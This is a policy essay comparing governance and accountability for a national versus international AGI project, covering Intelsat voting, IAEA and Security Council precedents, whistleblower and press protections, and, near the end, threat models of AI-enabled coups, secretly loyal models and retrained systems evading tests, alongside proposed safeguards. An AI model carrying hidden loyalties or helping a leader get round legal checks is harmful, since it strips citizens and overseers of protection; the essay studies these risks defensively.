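Intelsat, the model for this plan, was founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build one alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States shared the system to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and to keep the telephone company AT&T from having a monopoly. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival, realised they couldn't, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

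The founding treaty gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each (UK Government, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share just above half.

Most matters needed only a majority, but 14, including budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 points from other members on top of the largest member's vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the United States needed some European support. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, so Europe could delay the network but not stop it. With every share counted, the United States needs a little under a third of everyone else's votes in both Intelsat and MacAskill's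 plan.

Forethought reports that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may have encouraged the Americans to compromise, or the other members may have seen little point in forcing votes they would lose.

Intelsat's members also had rights to information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites, but the treaty required it to give any member of the governing committee the information they needed for their work. Committee members could also inspect the records of costs that members charged to the project. The AGI draft has no similar clause. An AGI project's staff would know far more than its board, so a right to information might help a small member more than a few extra votes would.

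The other members gained power over time. The founding treaty required members to negotiate permanent terms, which they set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971). It took effect in 1973 and capped each member at 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the board members, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking an important decision.

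The Americans had expected to make concessions like these, because they knew their technical lead would shrink. MacAskill's plan also starts with temporary terms, with permanent ones due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might no longer need anyone else's chips or scientists, so its partners could have much less to bargain with. The partners would be wiser to insist on settling the permanent terms before AGI arrives.

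The United States had power at Intelsat beyond its votes. The National Security Council's *Johnson Directive* (1965) committed the country to a single global system and allowed it to withhold space technology from other countries. France and West Germany began work on their own Symphonie satellites in June 1967, according to the CIA memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*.

Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* says the two Symphonie satellites were meant to compete with Intelsat, but Europe had no rocket to launch them. NASA launched them in 1974 and 1975 on the condition that their owners not use them commercially. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a rocket maker's account of its own origins, says this condition persuaded Europe to build a launcher. Ministers from ten countries approved Ariane 1 in July 1973, and it first flew in December 1979.

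The Europeans could escape American control in this case by building their own rocket, though it took them more than six years. Members of the AGI project could not legally build their own alternative, because they would have promised not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

### What rivals tell the nuclear inspectors

Security organisations often require unanimity, which protects each member but makes action slow, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an exception. Each of the 35 countries on its board has one vote, none has a veto, and most decisions need only a majority.

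Rival governments have helped the International Atomic Energy Agency catch cheats. In 1992 the agency's own samples suggested North Korea had lied about how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the agency's board saw American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The board backed a demand to inspect them, and in April it voted 28 to 2 to report North Korea to the Security Council.

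But governments choose what to reveal and when. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that it believed was a secret nuclear reactor. The United States had intelligence about the site but did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, when there was little left to inspect. The agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations in June 2011, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and the Security Council took no action.

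The board may also be more lenient with a powerful member's allies. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but didn't report the country to the Security Council. The decision may have been fair, since the quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated, but critics saw a double standard when the board found Iran in non-compliance the following year.

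### Bargains and vetoes at the Security Council

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Rival members have used the Council to expose each other, as the American ambassador did in October 1962 when he showed it photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their accusations can also be wrong. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council about biological and chemical weapons which Iraq did not have. Most members refused to authorise a war, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway. An AGI board would need its own experts to check one member's claims about another.

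Members also trade legal protections for things they want more. In July 2002 the United States threatened to end the UN's peacekeeping mission in Bosnia unless American personnel were safe from the new International Criminal Court. The Security Council agreed to exempt peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court for a year. Britain and France voted for the exemption, though both belonged to the court.

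The permanent members of the UN Security Council have often used vetoes to protect an ally. In October and November 2017, Russia cast three vetoes against extending an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, and the inquiry had to close. The last two came after the inquiry had blamed the Syrian government for killing dozens of people with sarin. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea while the panel was investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia. The United States has repeatedly used its veto to protect Israel. In June 2025, it vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported.

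Russia's vetoes were especially harmful because they shut down sources of information. An AGI treaty could avoid this by giving its inspectors a permanent mandate that needs no renewal vote.

### Whose interests do rivals protect?

These governments mostly acted to protect their own security, money and allies. On an AGI board, they would probably object if another member took control of the model, kept too much of the profit or used the system to spy on their ministers. They could check these abuses better than voters could, since they would understand the threat sooner and could vote against it the same day.

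Citizens also need protection from their own government. Suppose the project offered every member a tool that identified protest organisers from their phone records. No member would lose power to another, and several might want the tool, so all nine founders could approve it without acting against their own interests.

Governments cooperated similarly after the September 2001 attacks. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a human rights group, reported in 2013 that 54 foreign governments had helped the CIA secretly detain and transfer prisoners. Many were democracies. Some held prisoners for the agency, while others let its aircraft land or handed people over.

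Even open rivals may leave each other's citizens unprotected. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a report by the UN's own human rights office on China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

States sometimes hold one another to account even when they have little to gain. In September 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece's military government under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the investigation found that the Greek police had tortured prisoners. But states have brought only a few dozen cases under the convention in 70 years, while individuals, who can complain for themselves, have submitted more than a million complaints.

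The draft AGI treaty includes a promise not to use AI to persecute people, but it gives a persecuted person no way to complain. Only the members could enforce the promise, and only by a major decision, which the United States or any four founders could block. Citizens would be safer if the treaty let them take a complaint to a tribunal without their government's permission. Rivalry between members would add little to the protection that national courts and elections already give people against their own rulers.

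### Collusion, deadlock and withdrawal

The member states of an international AGI project might collude against everyone else. They would all share in the profits, so they would all gain from hurrying. Forethought concedes that outsiders would find it harder to put pressure on a coalition than on one country, because the coalition would be stronger and might contain the whole chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan could put pressure on a project run by the United States alone, because it would depend on them for chipmaking equipment.

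Adding members with different interests would make collusion harder, and MacAskill's plan encourages China to join. A secret bargain between nine governments is also hard to keep, since an election in any one of them could bring in ministers who never agreed to it. But new members would get no say under the six-founder rule, and all nine founders are friends or allies of the United States.

Deadlock becomes more likely as the required majority rises. That may be acceptable if the project has to wait for approval, as with an American licensing commission. Under MacAskill's plan, though, the United States would still control ordinary decisions while the board was deadlocked, so research inside the project could continue.

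Intelsat dealt with deadlock by making approval easier after 60 days. For a dangerous model, the rule could instead make stopping easier. Any four founders could order a 60-day halt, and six would have to agree to end it sooner. A group of members might abuse this power to extract concessions, but limiting repeated halts would reduce the damage.

A member that dislikes the checks can also leave. North Korea gave notice that it would quit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, within weeks of the demand to inspect its waste sites. It suspended that decision in June, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Greece's military government left the Council of Europe in December 1969, just before the other members could suspend it.

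Intelsat's founding treaty let any member leave on three months' notice. The AGI draft has no withdrawal clause, but a determined government might leave anyway. The World Health Organization's constitution also has no withdrawal clause, and the United States left in January 2026, a year after giving notice.

Withdrawal would at least be public, so the remaining members would get a warning that citizens rarely get about a secret national programme. Those members could cut off chips and spare parts, and the plan would also divide the model weights among the founders and give them kill switches for the data centres. Most members would lose access to AGI if they left. The United States would have half the project's computing power on its territory, so it would lose the least by leaving and could use the threat of withdrawal to gain more than any other member.

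## Can insiders and the press expose abuse in either kind of project?

The public usually learns about a secret programme because somebody who works on it talks. Suppose an engineer on an AGI project finds that its managers are illegally using the model to compile files on protest organisers. She could tell an official, a legislature or a journalist. Her risk would depend greatly on whether she works for the American government or an international organisation.

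### An engineer at the National Security Agency

Suppose first that she is a government employee and the project belongs to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives her a lawful route to Congress:

1. She takes her complaint to an inspector general, either the NSA's own or the one for all the intelligence agencies. It must be an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law in a classified intelligence activity.
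2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.
4. If the inspector general rejects it, she may go to the committees herself, but she must tell the head of the agency first and follow instructions on protecting the secrets.

A complaint that reached Congress in three weeks would arrive soon enough to matter even in a fast takeoff, but officials can delay it. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump was pressing Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it was not an "urgent concern". The inspector general told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they received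 it after 44 days instead of 21. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Congress has since let inspectors general decide what counts as urgent, but Trump has dismissed many more of them.

The engineer may not know her rights as a whistleblower. Wagner (2026) reports in *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* that an inspector general found the secrecy agreements NSA staff sign omit those rights. The administration was considering a standard agreement for the whole government at the time.

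### If the agency punishes her

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set out how to complain but "offered no specific protections", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief*. President Obama issued the first specific ban on reprisals in 2012, and Congress wrote much of it into law in 2014. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* names six agencies that the ban covers, including the NSA and the CIA, and lets the president add others. Defense Department staff outside the covered agencies normally have stronger rights, including an appeal to an independent board and then a court. A president could move an AGI project in that part of the department into the weaker system by designating it an intelligence unit, as long as he did so before anyone punished a whistleblower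 on the project.

The ban on retaliating against whistleblowers does not cover employees who merely disagree with policy or strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). An employee who reported illegal files on protesters would qualify for protection. A colleague who reported that the next model was too dangerous to train would have a weaker claim unless he could describe a specific danger. The agency can also defend itself by showing that it would have taken the same action against the employee without the disclosure.

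If the NSA demotes her, its own inspector general investigates first. She can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an outside review, according to *Making Lawful Disclosures*, official guidance from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. But Perry, in a study of these laws, notes that the review panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency. POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* similarly calls protections without independent enforcement "toothless". The head of the agency, who may have approved the files on protesters, therefore decides whether she gets her job back.

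The NSA could also end her career by revoking her security clearance, and *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) makes a revocation very hard to challenge. The Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, who worked at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking. It then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board hearing his appeal could check whether the Navy had followed the right steps, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance.

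Courts have also applied *Egan* to claims that a clearance decision was retaliatory, because a judge cannot easily decide that a security reason was a pretext without judging the reason itself. The 2014 law forbids revoking a clearance as a reprisal and allows up to $300,000 in damages, but appeals stay within the executive branch.

Some judges will still hear a claim that revoking a security clearance violated the Constitution. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the 2019 whistleblower. A federal judge blocked the order that December. The engineer would need a lawyer with a clearance, so she could be harmed if her lawyer's were revoked, even if she kept her own.

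A whistleblower who worked for a contractor, as Snowden did, had no statutory protection from dismissal until 2018. The law now forbids contractors from punishing staff for a protected disclosure, but it relies on the same inspectors general.

### The Espionage Act

None of these protections applies if she gives secrets to a newspaper. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to pass national defence information to someone not entitled to it, with up to ten years in prison for each count. It has no public-interest defence, so she could not win by proving that the files were illegal, and a judge would probably not let the jury hear why she acted. When Daniel Ellsberg was tried in 1973 for leaking the Pentagon Papers, the judge stopped him from explaining why he had copied them. Ellsberg went free only because the judge dismissed the case over government misconduct, including a burglary at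 his psychiatrist's office.

Using official channels first may not help an insider much. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, took his concerns about surveillance and waste to his superiors, congressional staff and the Defense Department's inspector general before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. They dropped all ten the next year in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour, but by then his career was over. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who sent a news site a single report on Russian hacking, received 63 months in prison in 2018.

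### What about the private laboratories?

An engineer who speaks out about an AI company that holds no government secrets risks lawsuits and lost equity more than prison. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection.

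The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that industry groups were still lobbying to add other measures to the defence bill in early November, so whistleblower protection still depended on the final text.

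California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, already protects whistleblowers at companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of the law, including a misleading safety statement. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest companies must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their boards every quarter on the reports it receives.

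LawAI also finds large gaps. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million, although the employee can also sue for damages. Contractors, who do much of the safety testing, have no protection. According to a bill analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments removed them from the bill.

California's SB 53 would do little to protect an engineer whose company built AGI for the government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and a state law cannot authorise her to show classified files to the state's attorney general. She could still report illegal conduct, but she would need a federal channel for classified evidence.

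### An engineer in an international organisation

Suppose instead that the engineer works for an international AGI project with the same staff rules as the United Nations. She could report the files to a manager, the internal investigators or the ethics office. The UN's protection policy, which dates from 2005 and took its present form in 2017, can also protect her if she goes to an outsider, subject to three conditions:

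- She needs to do so to prevent a serious threat to public health and safety, substantial damage to the organisation's operations, or a breach of national or international law.
- The internal channels will not work, because she has reason to fear retaliation from the people she would report to, the evidence would probably disappear, or the organisation has left her earlier report unanswered for six months.
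- She accepts no payment for it.

On paper, this is far more generous than American law. But six months is a long wait for an answer. In the earlier example of a secret decision in October 2027, the project finishes its first new generation of AI in that time.

If managers retaliate against an employee for reporting abuse, the ethics office has 30 days to decide whether she has a plausible case. If she does, investigators aim to examine it within 120 days, and the managers must prove that they would have taken the same action without her report. The ethics office then sends a recommendation to the secretary-general, who decides the case.

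An international organisation's immunity keeps a whistleblower on its staff out of national courts, so she depends on the organisation's own judges. Since 2009 UN staff have been able to challenge a decision that harms them in the UN Dispute Tribunal and then in an Appeals Tribunal. The tribunals can cancel a dismissal, but the UN may normally pay compensation instead, usually no more than two years' salary. Dozens of other bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, use the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which ruled for José Bustani. That tribunal can order reinstatement, though it often awards money. Outside contractors generally cannot use either system.

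### Wasserstrom and Kompass

James Wasserstrom, an American, ran the UN office that oversaw publicly owned companies in Kosovo. In 2007 he reported that senior UN officials might be taking bribes over a planned power station. The UN closed his office. UN police stopped him at the border and searched his home, and guards displayed his photograph to keep him out of UN buildings.

The ethics office found no retaliation against Wasserstrom. The Dispute Tribunal disagreed in 2012 and later awarded him $65,000, about 2% of what he had asked for. In 2014 the Appeals Tribunal cancelled all of the award except $15,000 for legal costs. It held that judges cannot review the ethics office's findings because the office only makes recommendations. This left Wasserstrom with no ruling that protected him, seven years after he spoke up. Also in 2014, the US Congress made 15% of American contributions to UN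 bodies conditional on better whistleblower protection.

In July 2014 Anders Kompass, a Swedish director at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave French diplomats a confidential report in which children in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French soldiers. France opened an investigation. The UN suspended Kompass in April 2015, and *The Guardian* published the story later that month. In early May the Dispute Tribunal ordered the UN to lift the suspension.

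Investigators cleared Kompass in January 2016. He resigned a few months later, saying that the officials who had failed the children faced no consequences. French judges eventually closed the case without sending any soldier to trial.

The tribunals helped Kompass within weeks because a suspension is a formal decision that judges can review. They could not help Wasserstrom challenge a finding by the ethics office. A treaty for an AGI project could fix this by letting the tribunal decide for itself whether managers had retaliated.

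In 2018 the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the whole UN system, compared 23 whistleblower policies from 28 organisations and found that none fully met all five of its standards of good practice. Two of its 11 recommendations would matter especially for AGI: each organisation should explain how staff can report its head, and staff should be able to appeal to an outside body when an ethics office finds no case. When the unit examined ethics offices again in 2021, it found progress but still wanted their heads to be more independent.

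| | Engineer at the NSA | Engineer under UN-style rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may she tell? | Superiors, inspectors general and the intelligence committees | Managers, investigators and the ethics office, and outsiders under strict conditions |
| Who decides on retaliation? | The head of the agency, after an inspector general reports | The head of the organisation, after the ethics office reports |
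| Can a judge help her? | Rarely, and hardly ever over a clearance | Yes, if she can point to a formal decision that harmed her |
| What can she hope for? | Her job back, if the agency agrees | Usually money |
| What if she goes to the press? | Possible prison | Possible dismissal, and prosecution if she reveals a member state's secrets |

An engineer on an international project has better access to a judge than an NSA engineer does, but less access to people who can stop the project. A congressional intelligence committee can question officials and cut funds, while a UN ethics office can do neither. An AGI treaty could give staff both kinds of access by letting them take complaints directly to the governing board or to a security-cleared committee in any member's parliament.

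### What may a newspaper print?

When the American press publishes government secrets, the source takes most of the legal risk. *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers on 13 June 1971, and the government obtained a court order to stop it two days later. On 30 June the Supreme Court lifted the order by six votes to three, because the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a ban before publication. But two of the justices in the majority suggested that prosecutors might still charge a newspaper after it published.

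A story about how to build AGI might get less protection than one about its misuse. In March 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after another publication printed similar information. A court might treat a leaked training method like the bomb article, but files on protesters are much more like the Pentagon Papers.

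After 2001 the press exposed much that Congress and the courts had missed or could not discuss. In April 2004 CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, which a soldier, Joseph Darby, had already given to Army investigators. *The Washington Post* revealed that some of the CIA's prisons were in eastern Europe, *The New York Times* first reported the wiretapping, and *The Guardian* and the *Post* published Snowden's documents.

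Editors have also delayed stories or left out details at the government's request. CBS held the Abu Ghraib pictures for two weeks at the military's request, the *Post* left out the names of the countries with CIA prisons, and the *Times* held the wiretapping story for more than a year. Officials would tell an editor with a story about an AGI project that publishing it could help China win, and the editor would find that claim hard to check.

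### Press passes and sources

In October 2025 the Pentagon announced that reporters could lose their passes if they asked unauthorised staff for classified or, in some cases, unclassified information. Singh (2026) reports in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* that only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon's press association agreed to sign the new policy. Reporters from the others gave up their passes.

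*The New York Times* sued, and Judge Paul Friedman blocked the policy. The Pentagon responded with new restrictions, including a rule that journalists must have an escort inside the building. In April 2026 Friedman found that the Pentagon was defying his order, and in June he halted the escort rule. In July an appeals court voted two to one to restore the rule while the case continued, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026).

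The White House lost a similar dispute more quickly. On 18 September 2026 President Trump announced a ban on reporters from CNN, MS NOW and Politico. They sued three days later and won a temporary order restoring their access three days after that, according to Gavel Grab's *Judge Blocks Trump’s Ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico Reporters* (2026). On 13 October Judge Timothy Kelly extended the protection for the rest of the lawsuit. The government's lawyers had argued that the ban was about national security, but Roberts (2026), in *In ‘Fake News’ Ban Hearing, Trump Is His Own DOJ’s Worst Enemy*, points out that the president himself attributed it to "bad stories".

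Courts can evidently protect reporters quickly when a government excludes them openly. But reporters found the CIA's prisons through confidential sources, and a press pass would not have led anyone to them. The greater danger to coverage of a secret AGI project is that sources will be too frightened to talk. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had mostly kept prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak cases. In January 2026 FBI agents investigating a contractor searched the home of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone and laptops.

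### Who would report on an international project?

Few newspapers have a reporter whose main job is to investigate an international organisation, and no freedom of information law gives the public a right to see UN files. Important stories have often come from other sources. In January 2004 an Iraqi newspaper, *Al-Mada*, printed a list of people who had allegedly received oil from Saddam Hussein under the Oil-for-Food Programme. In December 1998 Paul van Buitenen, a Dutch auditor at the European Commission, gave members of the European Parliament evidence of fraud there. The Commission suspended him on half pay, but the affair led it to resign three months later.

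Press coverage from several countries helps most when one government tries to suppress a story. In July 2013 British officials made *The Guardian* destroy the computers in London that held Snowden's files. The paper kept reporting because it had copies abroad. One country's press can also expose another country's conduct. In March 2003 the British newspaper *The Observer* published an NSA memo asking Britain to help spy on Security Council delegations before a vote on Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator in British intelligence, had leaked it. She lost her job, and prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case.

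European law may also be more lenient toward some sources. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Constantin Bucur, a Romanian intelligence employee who had been convicted after he used a press conference to reveal illegal phone tapping. The judges weighed the public's interest in the information against the harm from disclosing it. US courts cannot do this under the Espionage Act. Some staff of an AGI project with European members might therefore be able to speak out with less fear of prison than their American colleagues.

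But the press in ten member countries would add little if every member punished leaks severely, or if only Americans worked where the abuse took place. The United States can also pursue publishers abroad. Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, fought extradition from Britain for five years before he pleaded guilty to an Espionage Act charge in June 2024.

An international body can also bar a reporter more easily than the White House can. In 2018 the UN withdrew the accreditation of Matthew Russell Lee, a persistent critic who ran a small news site, saying that he had broken its rules. He called it retaliation. CNN got a judge's order within a week of the White House's ban, but Lee had no independent body to decide his dispute because the UN has immunity. An AGI treaty could waive immunity for disputes over press access, so that reporters could take them to court.

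## Would either set of checks still bind once the project has AGI?

CNN's reporters got back into the White House in September because officials there obeyed a judge's order. The judge had no police force to send if they refused. US marshals enforce federal court orders, but they work for the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss. Similarly, Congress can hold an official in contempt for ignoring a subpoena, but it normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute.

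Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 78 (1788) that the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used National Guard soldiers to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school, despite a federal court's desegregation order. The students could attend only after President Eisenhower sent in the army. If the president himself defies the court, the outcome depends on whether officials and soldiers carry out his orders.

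### People who refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Several commanders refused orders to remove its members, or stalled. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits the commanders with probably preventing a greater catastrophe.

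One person's refusal is often not enough to stop an order. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison for five years, and other commanders carried out the order.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI did the work of 18 of them and always obeyed, the chance that the order is carried out would rise to 81%.

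In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this restraint altogether. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. People who seize power illegally, or keep it illegally, have always needed many others to cooperate.
2. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would let a leader manage without them.
3. Whoever controls the AI's training could make it loyal to one person or a small group, either openly or in secret.
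4. If that group also had the most capable AI to itself, nobody else could easily detect the plan or resist it.

None of this requires an AI that escapes human control. The danger is greatest when the AI reliably does what its leader wants.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "henchman" for an AI that obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble. Unlike a soldier, who could go to prison for firing on protesters, an AI system has no fear of punishment.

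In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden for damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because the civil rights statute covers only persons. In a state with strong legal immunity, he could not sue the state either.

Governments may feel they have little choice about replacing people with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will come to see it as irresponsible to keep human operators when AI is faster and perhaps cheaper. As a counterweight, it suggests that each country could insist that its rivals keep people in control of their weapons. Americans had good reason to be glad of a human operator on the Soviet side in September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, the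 officer on duty, correctly judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm.

No US law would guarantee that the constitutional checks still bind once the project has AGI. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI.

### What would stop the project from ignoring its checks?

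Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the West's AI companies into one project would make the problem worse. Rival companies have the expertise to notice if a competitor's model has a hidden loyalty, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to stay in business, which gives everyone else access to powerful AI. A single project would not face this pressure to sell, and it would probably work more closely with the president than any of several companies could.

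The founders of a single project could try to make up for this. They could let outside companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But the project's leaders could reverse such policies more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Forethought asked what would stop a project with that much power from ignoring its checks, and had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

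Its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, but it calls this very uncertain. A single project could reduce racing between western companies, and power might become concentrated even with several projects.

A private company would find it harder to escape control than a government project. The government starts with far more force than the company and can take it over, as Forethought notes in its work on world government. A national project already belongs to the executive branch, which commands the army. If the project's leaders ignored Congress and the courts, no stronger authority in the country could step in.

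A treaty body would face the same question if most of its data centres stood in one country. The treaty could forbid the host government to enter them, but the host's police and soldiers would be close enough to seize them. On 26 July 1956 President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose largest shareholder was the British government. Egyptian officials occupied its offices that evening. Britain and France invaded in the autumn but withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal.

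A host that seized an AGI project could be harder to dislodge, because the AI might make it stronger every month. If the host were the United States, the other members would also be unable to turn to a more powerful country.

An international project's staff would be an advantage while the project still depended on them, because many of the engineers and guards would come from other countries and would have little reason to help the host take over. They could sound the alarm or stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a national project would give technical staff a similar role by letting them trigger an emergency pause. In either kind of project, this check would weaken as AI took over the staff's work.

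### Safeguards that don't rely on goodwill

Five proposals would make it physically or technically harder to ignore the checks.

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Who could undo it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Leaders who act through AI | Whoever can retrain or replace the model | In part: some public models refuse to help with illegal acts, but US law doesn't require this of government AI |
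| Comparable AI for courts, legislatures and opposition parties | The executive and the project's managers | The project, by keeping its best models to itself | Only for models that anyone can buy |
| Data centres in several countries | The largest host | Each host, by seizing the sites on its own soil | Companies have sites in many countries, but no treaty governs them as a shared project |
| Shared shutdown powers | A member that seizes a site | Whoever holds the site long enough to bypass the switch | Not for AGI, though some nuclear weapons have had comparable locks |
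| Divided model weights | Any group of members too small to unlock them | Anyone who copies the weights while the model is running | The method exists, but no known project divides its weights between states |

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. A government could use an agent in a sensitive job only after the agent had passed a test of whether it obeys these laws. They prefer the law to a company's own ethical rules because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

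All copies of a model are likely to respond to an order in much the same way, so 20 copies might give only one chance of a refusal, not the 20 separate chances that the 20 people gave in the earlier example. That is dangerous if the model always obeys. But if it reliably refuses unlawful orders, a leader can't get round a refusal by trying another copy, whereas China's leaders got round General Xu's by turning to someone else.

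Developers can't yet guarantee that an AI will follow any particular set of rules. Getting it to understand the law is a smaller obstacle. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. The scholars at the workshop had more trouble deciding how an AI should interpret an unclear law and how strictly it should obey.

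In a constitutional crisis, the president's lawyers would probably write an opinion that his order was lawful. An AI that accepted every such opinion would not constrain him. If it instead predicted how the courts would rule, it might guess wrong and block an elected president's lawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a compromise from the *AI 2027* scenario in which military AI stays out of genuinely ambiguous crises and leaves them to human soldiers. This works only if the army still has enough human soldiers to handle such a crisis.

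Anthropic already asks for something similar from Claude. The constitution it published in January 2026 instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that the document covers only the general-access models. Anthropic has said that it would not necessarily train models for the military on the same text. In the dispute with the Defense Department, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons came from a contract.

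Abiri concludes that a company's document cannot constrain a state, and that public institutions must do so. The D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens his case, because the judges counted Claude's refusals as a reason the department could exclude it. A company that offered law-following AI might lose government business to one that didn't, unless Congress required every supplier to offer it.

Even then, officials could retrain a model after it passed the test. An auditor outside the executive could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved version and check that the government was still running that version. Replacing a model outright may take longer than a president expects. According to Abiri, American forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran after Trump banned it, because it was so deeply built into their classified systems.

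### AI for the overseers

A court or committee with its own AI could read millions of records and question the project's technical claims. AI agents may be easier to audit than civil servants, because they produce a written trail that other AI systems can check. Forethought proposes that the government log everything its AI does and use software to flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee.

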